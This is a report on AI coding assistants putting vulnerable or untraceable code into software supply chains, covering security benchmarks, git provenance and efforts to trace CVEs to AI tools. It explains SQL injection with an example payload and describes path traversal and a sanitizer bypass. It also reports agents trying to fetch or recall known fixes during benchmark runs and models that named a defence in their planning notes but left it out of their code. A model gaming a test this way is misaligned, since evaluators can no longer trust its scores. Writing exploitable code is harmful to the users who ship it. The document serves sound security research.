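# AI coding assistants and vulnerable or untraceable code in software supply chains

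## How code enters a product and what a coding assistant changes

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to write computer code. Code editors have suggested completions for half-typed words for about thirty years, but they began using language models for this only around 2020. eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development*, a technology review from the European Union agency that runs large border and justice databases, describes how assistants progressed from completing lines to answering questions in a chat window, and then to drawing on a whole repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history). The newest kind, the coding agent, takes a request in plain language and then reads files, runs commands and edits the repository over many steps.

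Developers estimate that AI writes about half of their new code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming tools, reports that agents wrote an average of 47% of code entirely from May to July. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 51.9% for the second quarter across more than 400 companies, up from 27.4% one quarter earlier. Both figures depend on people's memory of what they did. The three shares in the JetBrains survey (agent-written, AI-assisted, handwritten) add up to 112% because the analysts averaged the midpoints of answer ranges. DX interprets its figure as the share of work that developers hand over, which may differ from the share of lines. Google stated in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that AI generates 75% of its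 new code and that engineers approve it, but did not describe how it measures that share.

A product's software supply chain is all the outside code, tools and services that go into building it. People and coding assistants both bring in outside code, either as a dependency (a separately published package that the project declares by name and version) or as text copied into the project's own files. A security flaw can enter just as easily either way, but the project's developers are more likely to hear about a flaw in a dependency than one in copied text.

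### Declared dependencies

A developer who needs encryption in a Python program normally uses an existing package instead of writing the code. They add one line, such as `cryptography==41.0.3`, to a text file called the manifest. The line specifies the package and its exact version. When someone builds the program, a package manager downloads that version from a public registry, along with the packages it depends on and their own dependencies, so a typical application ends up with dozens or hundreds of packages.

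*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with this package as an example. An assistant writes correct code and labels the import with version 41.0.3. That version exists and installs without any warning, so the developer could miss its seven known vulnerabilities.

Each of the seven has a CVE, a public identifier for one specific vulnerability in one specific product or code base. (A CWE, by contrast, identifies a kind of weakness. SQL injection, where an attacker slips database commands into an input field, is CWE-89 wherever it occurs.) Each also has an advisory, a notice that lists the vulnerable versions and the fix, usually a newer version. Public databases, including the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's own, collect these records. A software composition analysis tool reads the manifest, looks up `cryptography` at 41.0.3, finds a match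 and raises an alert. The developer changes the version number, runs the tests and ships the program again. They can do this without reading the faulty code or knowing which function contains it.

Customers can run the same check on a finished product if it comes with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of its components. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner looks up each listed component's standard identifier in the vulnerability records. This works only if the identifier is present and correct.

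A team that receives an alert must also still update the dependency. An older study by Kula and colleagues found that 81.5% of the systems it examined kept outdated dependencies with known vulnerabilities. The declared route therefore works less well in practice than in theory, but a team that wants to check its exposure can do so in minutes.

### Copied text

Programmers have also always copied code. They paste snippets from forum answers, or copy a folder of another project's files into their own, which they call vendoring. They often have a good reason, such as the original project being slow to accept a fix.

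The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, contained code that its developers had copied from zlib, a compression library. In 2016 a vulnerability in zlib was listed as CVE-2016-9840, and its maintainers fixed it. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy stayed unpatched for nearly nine years. The advisory concerned zlib, and a composition scan of the Point Cloud Library would have raised no alert because the copied code had no entry in the manifest. A developer who learned of the vulnerability another way would have had no version number to update, and would have had to find the copied lines and repair them by hand.

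He and colleagues then measured how common this is. In a 0.1% sample of the commits in a vast archive of public code, they found 690,500 events in which a file's exact contents turned up in a second project. Only 4.3% of these events left any pointer to the file's origin, and 2.0% left a pointer to a version. Those shares are a little low because the total includes the 29% of events that the researchers attributed to coincidence or code generators. Counting only the eleven kinds of real copying raises the first figure to roughly 5.5%. For vendored libraries, where an origin matters most for security, it is about 10%. A separate search for copies of known vulnerable files found 17,314 commits that had copied one. Where the researchers could date both events, the median time between the original project's fix and a change to the copy was 640 days.

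The method finds only whole files that match byte for byte, so it misses copies with even one altered character and short snippets inside larger files. One such snippet is well documented. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces a few lines of JavaScript for a simple web server back to a code-sharing page from 2010. The lines take the path in a visitor's web address, attach it to the server's public folder and return whatever file is there. A path with enough `../` steps leads out of that folder to the rest of the machine, a weakness called path traversal (CWE-22). Commenters pointed this out in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the code and called it safe because they had used ordinary browsers or a common download tool, which silently remove the `../` before sending the request.

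By then the snippet had spread to courses and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and from there into projects across GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. The researchers broke into 1,756 of those projects in a test environment. The snippet, which dated from 2010, was not a named package that an advisory could cover. Two prominent projects received their own CVEs, but these didn't cover the other projects, so the team had to find and inform maintainers one by one. Of 464 full reports, 63 led to a fix.

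Static analysis, which searches source code for faults without running it, did help the team find the copies. A static analyzer looks for the weakness itself, so it can find it in code that has no name or recorded origin. But someone has to write a rule for that weakness and run it on every project separately. The rules also misfire or flag code that is hard to attack. Of the 4,489 flagged programs that the team managed to start, 2,733 withstood its automated attacks.

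### What git records about a line of code

If no manifest records where code came from, the next place to look is the project's history, which is nearly always kept in git, the standard program for tracking versions of source code. Git saves each set of changes as a commit. A commit stores the state of the files, a link to the previous commit, an author's name and email address, the time, and the author's description of the change. Git takes the name from the settings on the author's computer and does not check it.

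The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, who made that commit and when. It doesn't necessarily show where the code came from. If Maria pastes forty lines from a forum and commits them, `git blame` shows her name, as it does if an agent writes the lines and commits them under her account. If a colleague later re-indents the file, it shows the colleague's name on the re-indented lines.

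A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, made up of a label and a value. "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and an email address, began as a way to credit a second person. Several assistants now add their own names this way, and some projects use "Assisted-by" for the same purpose. Because trailers are ordinary text, anyone can leave them out or delete them. They can also be lost by accident in a squash merge, which combines the commits of a finished piece of work into one.

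Researchers count these marks because little else is visible from outside. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used packages and looks for assistants named as commit authors, in trailers or in a few tool-specific formats. The marked share of commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Much of the increase came in February and March from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Commits with its co-author trailer rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those with a trailer from its rival Cursor rose from 1 to 48. The analyst firm RedMonk looked at fifteen infrastructure projects and fewer kinds of mark, and found under 1% for the first half of 2026. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found the highest share, with an agent's mark on 17.8% of pull requests (proposals to merge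 a batch of commits into a project), but in a small sample of the 1,990 newest public ones at the end of November.

The difference between the 47% in the JetBrains survey and the 5% in the commit count doesn't measure hidden AI code. The survey covers paid work of all kinds, while the count covers a few thousand widely used open-source projects, where maintainers may be more conservative. A commit also counts once whether it changes one line or ten thousand. Still, whether AI-assisted work is marked depends heavily on product defaults. Agents that run in a terminal tend to sign their commits, as Amplifying points out, while work done inside an editor often goes out under the developer's name alone. A mark is therefore decent evidence that an assistant took part, but a missing mark is very little evidence that none did.

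### Where an assistant's code comes from

An assistant draws on its model's weights, the material it reads while working, and the packages it selects. Each source introduces different faults.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well across a collection that includes a great deal of public code. The model learns common patterns strongly, whether or not they are secure. Akhoundali and colleagues asked chatbots of the time, including GPT-3.5, for a simple file server, and 76 of 80 answers had the path traversal vulnerability. Sometimes the model also retains a particular passage, and its output then matches a piece of training code except for small edits (near-verbatim reproduction) or behaves like it in different words (functional reproduction). The weights don't record which files a pattern came from, so the output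 doesn't identify its source. The weights also stop changing when training ends, so an assistant may call functions that a library has since retired.

While they work, agents search the repository and open files that look relevant, and the text of those files goes into the model's input. This is how new code comes to fit the conventions of old code, but it is also why a safety check missing from one file can be missing from the next, a fault called vulnerability propagation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by blanking out parts of well-known C and C++ projects and having agents fill the gaps.

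Their transcripts also show models trying to use the other sources. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the project's original code in half of its runs, and failed only because the test machines had no network access. GLM 5.3, the one model whose reasoning the researchers could read, produced statements about remembering the original in 64% of runs. The researchers did not check whether the remembered code was correct, so this is evidence only of attempted recall. An agent with a working connection could have pasted in the original file, and the commit would not show where it came from unless someone recorded the source.

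Packages are the third source. The assistant writes an import line and perhaps a version, and unless it consults the registry, both come from training data. The version may be years old and vulnerable, like `cryptography` 41.0.3. The package may also not exist, which researchers call package hallucination, and an attacker can then register the name and publish malware under it. In both cases, the package is at least declared as a dependency. A composition scan will flag a vulnerable old version, but only after the assistant has written it into the manifest.

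Code that an assistant produces from its weights or copies from a neighboring file enters the product as text, as the zlib copy did. Rasheed and colleagues remark that AI code generators tend to avoid dependencies and write the needed code directly into the project, and they expect this to make unidentifiable copies more common, though they give no measurement. Avoiding a package also means it can't bring in a vulnerability later. But if the inlined code derives from a package with a flaw, the advisory for that package will not reach the project. A developer who accepts an assistant's version may not know there was an original, whereas one who pasted from a forum had at least seen the page.

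## Insecure output: what counts as a vulnerability and how often tests find one

Insecure code from an assistant can come from the model's weights, a neighboring file or a package. Published estimates of how often assistants produce insecure code range from about a quarter of outputs to nearly four-fifths. Some of the variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in the evidence required to call code vulnerable and in which outputs are counted.

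### Scanners, exploits and expert readers

Some studies run a static analyzer, or scanner, over the output and count a program as vulnerable if the tool flags a CWE. Others start the program and attack it with a prepared exploit, such as a malicious web request. In a few, a security expert reads the code and decides whether it is vulnerable.

These methods can disagree even about a few lines. The Python function below looks up a customer's orders by name:

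```python
def get_orders(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If a visitor types `Smith`, the database returns Smith's orders. Typing `' OR '1'='1` instead closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders. This is SQL injection, and all three methods would catch it, but small changes to the function would make their results differ. Suppose the scanner flags any query built by joining pieces of text, and the exploit sends exactly the string above.

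| Change to the function | Scanner | Exploit | Expert, on injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flags it | Succeeds | Vulnerable |
| Delete " OR " from the name first | Flags it | Fails | Vulnerable |
| Reject names with anything but letters and digits | Flags it | Fails | Safe |
| Send the name to the database separately from the query | No flag | Fails | Safe |

Deleting " OR " stops the ready-made exploit, but an attacker can type the word in lowercase. Rejecting punctuation blocks the attack, which needs a quotation mark, but the scanner still flags the joined text. The last version uses the standard fix, a prepared statement, which makes the database treat the name as data and never as part of a command. An expert might still object to all four versions because none of them checks that the visitor is Smith, and a test for SQL injection doesn't cover missing permission checks.

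Real scanners are more sophisticated than this one, but they also simplify their analysis. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, says in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) that its tool follows data from function to function but does not account for which conditions the program has already checked. Such a scanner can misclassify the version that rejects punctuation. Veracode limited its tests to four weaknesses on which it considers the tool very accurate, and didn't review the results by hand.

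A successful exploit is stronger evidence, because it demonstrates the flaw. But researchers can't try every malicious input, so Sun and colleagues point out that the share of programs that survive is only an upper limit on the share that are secure. Some benchmarks use tests that programmers wrote for one particular fix, and these can also reject secure code that solves the problem differently. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people review every such test and rewrite the ones that depended on details of the original fix. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, a post for the security company Endor Labs, that a small set of Zhao, Wang and colleagues' tasks still required details that nobody was likely to guess. Endor Labs now leaves those tasks out of its scores.

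Expert reading is too slow for thousands of programs, so researchers mostly use it in this way, to check the automated methods.

### Which outputs to count

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure. A model can avoid SQL injection, for instance, by leaving out the query altogether. Veracode does not test whether the code works, though its staff checked a small subset by hand and found such empty solutions extremely rare. Newer benchmarks give credit only to code that both works and withstands attack. Sun and colleagues write this score as

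$$\text{pass}^{\text{sec}} = \mathbb{E}_t\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\prod_{v}\text{pass}_t(y)\times\text{sec}_t^{v}(y)\right]$$

Here *y* is one program that an agent wrote for task *t*. The factor "pass" is 1 if the program passes its functional tests and 0 otherwise. The factor "sec" is 0 if an exploit for vulnerability class *v* succeeds and 1 otherwise. Because the factors are multiplied, a program scores 1 only if it passes its functional tests and every exploit fails. The two E's denote averages over repeated attempts and over tasks.

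Zhao and colleagues score programs by the same rule, and their main result shows how much the denominator matters. They gave 186 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, one of several harnesses (the software that lets a model read files and run commands). The code worked in 57.0% of tasks, which is 106, and it was both working and secure in 11.8%, which is 22. That leaves 84 programs that worked but failed a security test. The same run therefore supports very different headlines:

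- 12% of attempts were correct and secure (22 of 186).
- 45% of attempts produced working but vulnerable code (84 of 186).
- 79% of the working code was vulnerable (84 of 106).

The 79% figure applies to a developer who accepts any code that passes the functional tests. The 45% figure happens to equal the failure rate Veracode published in 2025, but Veracode's rate covers all code that compiled, whether or not it worked.

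Measuring security only among working solutions can skew comparisons between models, because a weak model may solve only the easy tasks, where security could be easier too. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared models on just the tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Claude solved about three times as many tasks in SWE-agent, however, so the models' ranking depends on the measure used.

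### Scanner tests: Copilot in 2021 and Veracode since 2025

The 40% figure often cited in discussions of AI code comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) by Pearce and colleagues. They designed 89 scenarios around 18 common weaknesses and had GitHub Copilot, then a new tool for completing lines, finish the programs. About 40% of the results were vulnerable, according to a scanner or the researchers' own reading. The team did not test whether the programs worked. The result is now mainly of historical interest because Copilot's models have changed many times.

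Veracode has repeated the same test since 2025. Each of the 80 tasks is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what belongs there. The prompt doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. The weaknesses are SQL injection; outdated cryptography; cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralizing it, so that a script hidden in the text runs in other people's browsers; and log injection, where a visitor's text reaches a log file unfiltered, which lets the visitor forge entries.

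The 2025 report covered more than 100 models and found that 55% of outputs passed the scan. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) also reported an average of 55%, although by then more than 95% of outputs were syntactically correct. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, reported an average of 56%. More than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%.

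In October, Veracode (2026) announced its "first meaningful gain", an average pass rate of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The company called this a record, up from 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025. The 72% and 73% scores may represent the same number of passes, since 58 out of 80 tasks is 72.5%, which can be rounded to either figure.

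The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a software blogger's close reading of the October results, noticed that the scores by type of weakness don't add up to the headline. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, so the mean of the four should come close to the overall average. It falls short in every round, and by more in October than before:

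| Pass rate | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Mean of these four | 48% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The mean of the four improved by about one point between July and October, while the headline figure improved by six. The breakdown may include older models that the headline figure leaves out, but Veracode has not explained the difference. The set of models also grew, from 11 in July to 18 in October by Vonk's count, so stronger new models could have raised the average even if no existing model improved.

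The low scores for cross-site scripting and log injection come partly from the design of the test. Code needs to neutralize text only if it could come from an outsider. The test gives the model one isolated function, and Veracode acknowledges that the function doesn't contain the information needed to tell where the text comes from. For SQL injection, in contrast, a prepared statement is always the right choice. A model with perfect scores on SQL injection and cryptography and average scores on the other two would get about 56% to 58% overall. This may explain why so many models clustered just below that level for so long.

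It also means that the leading models must handle cross-site scripting and log injection differently from the others. To reach 73% overall, even a model with perfect scores on the two easier weaknesses would have to pass 46% of the tasks on these two, several times the published averages. Perhaps the leading models neutralize text by default when its source is unclear.

### Attacks on whole programs and real projects

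In BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in 2025, models write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The benchmark then runs expert-designed exploits against the result. These succeeded against roughly half of the programs that worked. AutoBaxBench extends the approach with automatically generated tasks. Some of its exploits send malicious requests and check for leaked records, while others check the application's stored data for problems such as plain-text passwords. Sun and colleagues cite its results as evidence that newer models write fewer vulnerabilities, but still more than a negligible number.

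Most programming work happens in existing projects. SecRepoBench removes a region from real C and C++ code, has a model fill it in, and tests the result for memory errors. SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, does something similar for Python with larger pieces of code. It is named after vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and barely review the result.

The researchers started from more than 20,000 commits that fixed a vulnerability. For each one, they took the version of the code just before the fix and used an AI agent to delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request for the feature in plain language, without mentioning the security problem. They kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. The remaining 186 tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness.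 The average project has 236,000 lines, and the average reference solution has 175 lines.

One task asks for `verify_password()`, a function in the web framework Django that checks a password against a stored, scrambled copy. The scrambling is deliberately slow, and the secure version does it even when an account has no usable password. Claude's version immediately returned "no" in that case. That answer is correct, and the code passed the functional tests, but an attacker who measures response times can use the difference to find out which usernames exist. No single line of the code is obviously dangerous, so a scanner that searches for unsafe functions would not flag it.

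Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, and none of the twelve combinations produced code that was both correct and secure in more than 12.9% of tasks. These rates don't measure performance in everyday programming, because each task comes from a place where the original programmers had written vulnerable code, so those programmers would score zero.

### Newer models on the same tasks

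Endor Labs has continued to run the SusVibes tasks on new models. It publishes the results in its *AI Code Security Benchmark* and discusses them in posts such as *GPT-5.5 sets a new code security record with Cursor, not Codex*. The scores below all come from models running in Claude Code. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Works but is vulnerable |
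|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 20.1% | 23% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 50% |

Veracode's claim that security doesn't improve with capability fits the first three rows well. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, which Endor Labs tested in February and March 2026, the share of tasks with working code rose from 45% to 78%, while the secure share of that code stayed between 12% and 14%. The secure share then more than tripled, so this benchmark no longer supports the claim.

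Users may not have felt much safer, because the share of attempts that produced working but vulnerable code (last column) rose as agents became more capable. Weak agents often produce nothing usable, and code that doesn't work rarely reaches customers. The share peaked at about two-thirds and is 50% for Fable 5.1, which is still higher than for Sonnet 4.

The exact scores warrant caution. The original fixes are public, so a model may have memorized them. Endor Labs gives no credit when an agent recovers the known fix from memory, the web or the project's history. An automated system flags suspicious runs, and a language model makes the final decision. This changes the ranking, since Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% when memorized solutions are included. Compagna also compares single runs. The published percentages are all consistent with 179 scored tasks, so Fable 5.1's five-point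 lead would be nine tasks.

The harness affects results too. Endor Labs reports that GPT-5.5 wrote working code in 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in OpenAI's own Codex. It wrote code that was both working and secure in 23.5% of tasks in Cursor and 20.1% in Codex, a much smaller gap. When models are tested in different harnesses, readers can therefore mistake a difference in software for a difference between models.

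A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov found a similar gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Kabanov tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for older models. But only 24% to 36% of the new answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study and said it did not design the tests. Like Veracode and Endor Labs, it benefits commercially when AI-written code looks risky, which is a reason to prefer results that others can reproduce. The early Endor Labs scores do come close to those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that Sonnet 4 in Claude Code was correct and secure in 5.9% of tasks.

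All these tests examine code written on request for a benchmark, so they can't show how often vulnerable AI-written code reaches real projects or how AI-written code compares with human-written code.

### Why models write insecure code

Veracode's main explanation is training data. Public code nearly always compiles, because programmers rarely save code that doesn't, but much of it contains vulnerabilities. Some projects, such as the teaching application WebGoat, are insecure on purpose. If nothing marks the insecure examples, the model learns both the safe and the unsafe way of doing something as normal. The path traversal snippet from 2010 that chatbots kept reproducing fits this account. Java's results may fit it too. Only 29% of Java outputs passed Veracode's scan in 2025, against 55% to 62% for the other languages. Java was in wide use before programmers recognized SQL injection as a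 problem, so public Java code may contain more of the old patterns.

None of these studies varied the training data, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It also can't fully explain the results, because Veracode remarks that most models train on essentially the same public code, yet GPT-5's reasoning versions scored 70% to 72% in the same period that the average model scored 55%. Vonk's related explanation for the small gain in cross-site scripting is that modern web frameworks neutralize text by default, so newer public code contains more safe examples.

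A second proposed cause is how developers reward models during training. In the later stages, a model typically writes code, automated tests check it, and the model's weights shift toward whatever passed. A query vulnerable to injection returns the same results on ordinary input as a safe one, so it gets the same reward. This could produce the pattern in the first three rows of the SusVibes results. Zhao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Gemini 3 Pro. In SWE-agent it solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but across all harnesses it scored lower on security (21.4% against 30.4%) on the tasks that every model had solved. The evidence is indirect because the companies don't publish how they reward their models.

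Prompts are the most visible cause. A developer who asks for a database query usually describes the data they want, not how to build the query safely, which leaves that choice to the model. Veracode deliberately tests this situation. But a lack of security instructions can't explain the SusVibes results, because Zhao and colleagues included a general reminder to consider security, and Endor Labs tells agents to follow security best practices.

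Missing context explains some failures, especially in Veracode's isolated functions. In 2025 the company thought it unlikely that language models would ever trace unsafe data through a large application unaided. Agents can now read the whole project, which sometimes helps them avoid a vulnerability. One SusVibes task concerns html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous tags from web text. The original version removed the tags first and then converted unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script tag in extra-wide characters, which got past the removal step and became a working tag after conversion. Fable 5.1 rewrote the roughly 300-line function to do the conversion first, and Compagna found no sign that the model had reproduced the published fix from its training data.

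Most attempts still fail with the same access, and lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason. In several of Kabanov's cases, a model's planning notes included the exact defense, but its code left it out. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 list the weaknesses that might apply before it started each task. Its lists included 67% of the relevant weaknesses for secure solutions and 56% for solutions that worked but were vulnerable. Listing the right weakness made a secure solution somewhat more likely, but the model often still wrote the flaw it had listed.

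## Insecure AI-written code in real repositories and vulnerability databases

Researchers can measure how much insecure AI-written code ends up in real projects only if they can identify which code AI wrote. They also need comparable human-written code to find out whether the same developers would have written more secure code without an assistant. Such code is much harder to get because a project's history rarely shows that no assistant was used.

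### Tracing a CVE back to an AI tool

Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, traces published vulnerabilities back to their origins. One of its cases concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through chat apps. Users can list which accounts on the chat service Feishu may send OpenClaw instructions. The code was supposed to compare each sender's fixed ID with the list, but it also accepted display names, which senders can change. An attacker could send OpenClaw instructions by changing their display name to an ID on the list.

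The project's software traces such a case in four steps:

1. It loads advisories from copies of the public databases and looks for a link to the commit that fixed the flaw. If there is no link, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the CVE number.
2. It reads the fix to see which lines changed, then runs `git blame` on the version just before the fix to see which commit wrote those lines. In a case like OpenClaw's, this should lead to the commit that added the comparison with display names.
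3. It checks that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author trailer, a bot's email address or a tool's standard wording. It ignores bots that do routine chores, such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies.
4. A language model works out the root cause from the fix, then judges whether the marked commit introduced it.

The second step is the most likely to fail. If a fix only adds a missing check, it changes no faulty line, so `git blame` has no obvious starting point. Blame can also point to a commit that only moved the code, so the fourth step is necessary. The project's code page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, describes further safeguards. For squash merges, the software requests the original commits from GitHub. A language model first screens the cases, with about 80% accuracy, and an AI agent then investigates those that pass in the repository.

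By March 20, 2026, the team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them as critical and 25 as high severity. About 18 of the 74 came from 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The project's dashboard listed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories when its coverage stopped on March 24.

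Commits with Claude Code's trailer multiplied over the months when the count rose from 6 to 35, so there was far more code marked as AI-written in which to find flaws. The increase doesn't mean that AI-written code became six times as dangerous.

### Why the count is too low, and what it can't rank

The 78 cases make up 0.17% of the advisories, but the software could never have traced most of the others, because only 24% of the advisories (about 11,200) came with a fix. The cases are 0.7% of the advisories with a fix. The software cannot trace most flaws that are in closed-source products or that never receive an advisory.

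The detected number leaves out cases where the code carries no trace of an AI tool. OpenClaw has over 300 security advisories, and Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracking project, told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenClaw's developers rely heavily on vibe coding. But they had removed most traces of AI tools, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like OpenClaw, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the detected number, or roughly 400 to 700.

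That estimate is little more than an informed guess. OpenClaw is an unusual project, and nobody has established how many of its 300 flaws an AI tool introduced. OpenClaw also accounts for about 20 of the 74 confirmed cases, more than a quarter, so the count depends heavily on which projects attract people looking for vulnerabilities. The team calls its numbers a "strict lower bound", which is correct with respect to missed cases. But it also warns of possible errors, and if any of the 74 were wrongly attributed to AI tools, the true number could be lower.

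Hanqing Zhao gave The Register another reason not to treat the count as a rate. Claude Code alone accounts for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if AI tools had caused only 74 of the vulnerabilities, their code would be implausibly safe compared with human code. The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates how many AI-caused vulnerabilities the count misses, because many vulnerabilities disclosed in early 2026 were in code written before agents existed. Even perfect detection would therefore find that AI's share of vulnerabilities was well below its share of current commits.

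Claude Code was responsible for 27 of the 35 cases in March, GitHub Copilot for 4, Devin for 2, and Cursor and Aether for 1 each. These counts are a poor basis for ranking the tools, because Claude Code is very popular and Hanqing Zhao says that it always signs its commits, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. If a tool stopped signing its commits, fewer cases could be traced to it, even if its code stayed the same.

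A signature also covers a whole commit, which may include a person's edits. Because of this, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searches for AI signatures in commits that fix vulnerabilities, calls its results only "candidate" AI fixes. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) instead searches for commit messages in which developers blame an AI tool, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Its search of public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 found only 914 commits to check by hand, covering bugs of every kind. Developers evidently write such messages too rarely for this method to replace signatures.

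### Scans of committed code and pull requests

Other researchers start with code that credits an AI tool and scan it for flaws, whether or not anyone has reported one. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT". CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, found at least one weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the 7,117 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files they could analyze. More than 90% of the files they collected credited ChatGPT. They treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the first flaw typically appeared 43 lines below it, so a person may have written some of the flagged code.

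Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed 302,579 commits signed by five assistants. They scanned each project before and after the commit and counted only new problems on lines that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 issues, of which 22,687 (4.7%) were security problems. These came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those studied. Nearly all the other issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain.

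Some of these issues are much more serious than others. In one project, Copilot wrote a call that passes a fixed command to the operating system's shell. Nobody can exploit that now, but it would become dangerous if a later change let a visitor's text into the command. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database query, a possible SQL injection that stayed in the repository for several weeks. The scanner counts each as one issue. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues of all types by hand, they judged about 86% to be real.

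C and C++ programs manage memory directly, which leads to typical flaws of their own. In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) collected 21,430 functions in these languages from AI-marked commits and scanned them with three methods. At least two methods flagged 1,540 functions (7.2%), mostly for copying or writing data beyond the space reserved for it. Only one method flagged another 12.5%, which the researchers left unclassified. Counting these as vulnerable would raise the rate to almost 20%. A single project, Serial Studio, supplied 29% of the functions.

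Two studies examine pull requests that agents submitted up to the summer of 2025. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 that dealt with security. Semgrep, a static analyzer that Liu and colleagues also used, reported at least one new finding in 104 of them (15.4%). The most common was an inefficient search pattern, which an attacker can exploit by sending text that takes the program a very long time to process. The 853 findings were unevenly spread, with 109 in a single pull request that the maintainers rejected. Maintainers merged 52% of the 675, including many with findings.

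Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, examined 4,762 pull requests to Python projects that maintainers closed without comment. In 98.5% of them, the number of Semgrep findings did not change. OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,557 of the pull requests, so this is essentially a study of Codex. Maintainers accepted 95.7% of the Codex pull requests. The researchers also counted fixed and introduced flaws separately and were surprised to find nearly identical percentages for the same weaknesses, which they attributed to coincidence. More likely, some edits moved old code, so the same flaw disappeared in one place and reappeared in another. Liu and colleagues matched such shifted findings.

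| Sample | What counts as a hit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7,117 files with an AI credit | Any weakness flagged by CodeQL | 12.1% of files |
| 302,579 AI-signed commits | New security issue on a changed line | 1.7% of commits |
| 21,430 C and C++ functions | Flags from at least two of three methods | 7.2% of functions |
| 675 security-related pull requests | Any new Semgrep finding | 15.4% of pull requests |
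| 4,762 pull requests closed without comment | Any net change in findings, up or down | 1.5% of pull requests |

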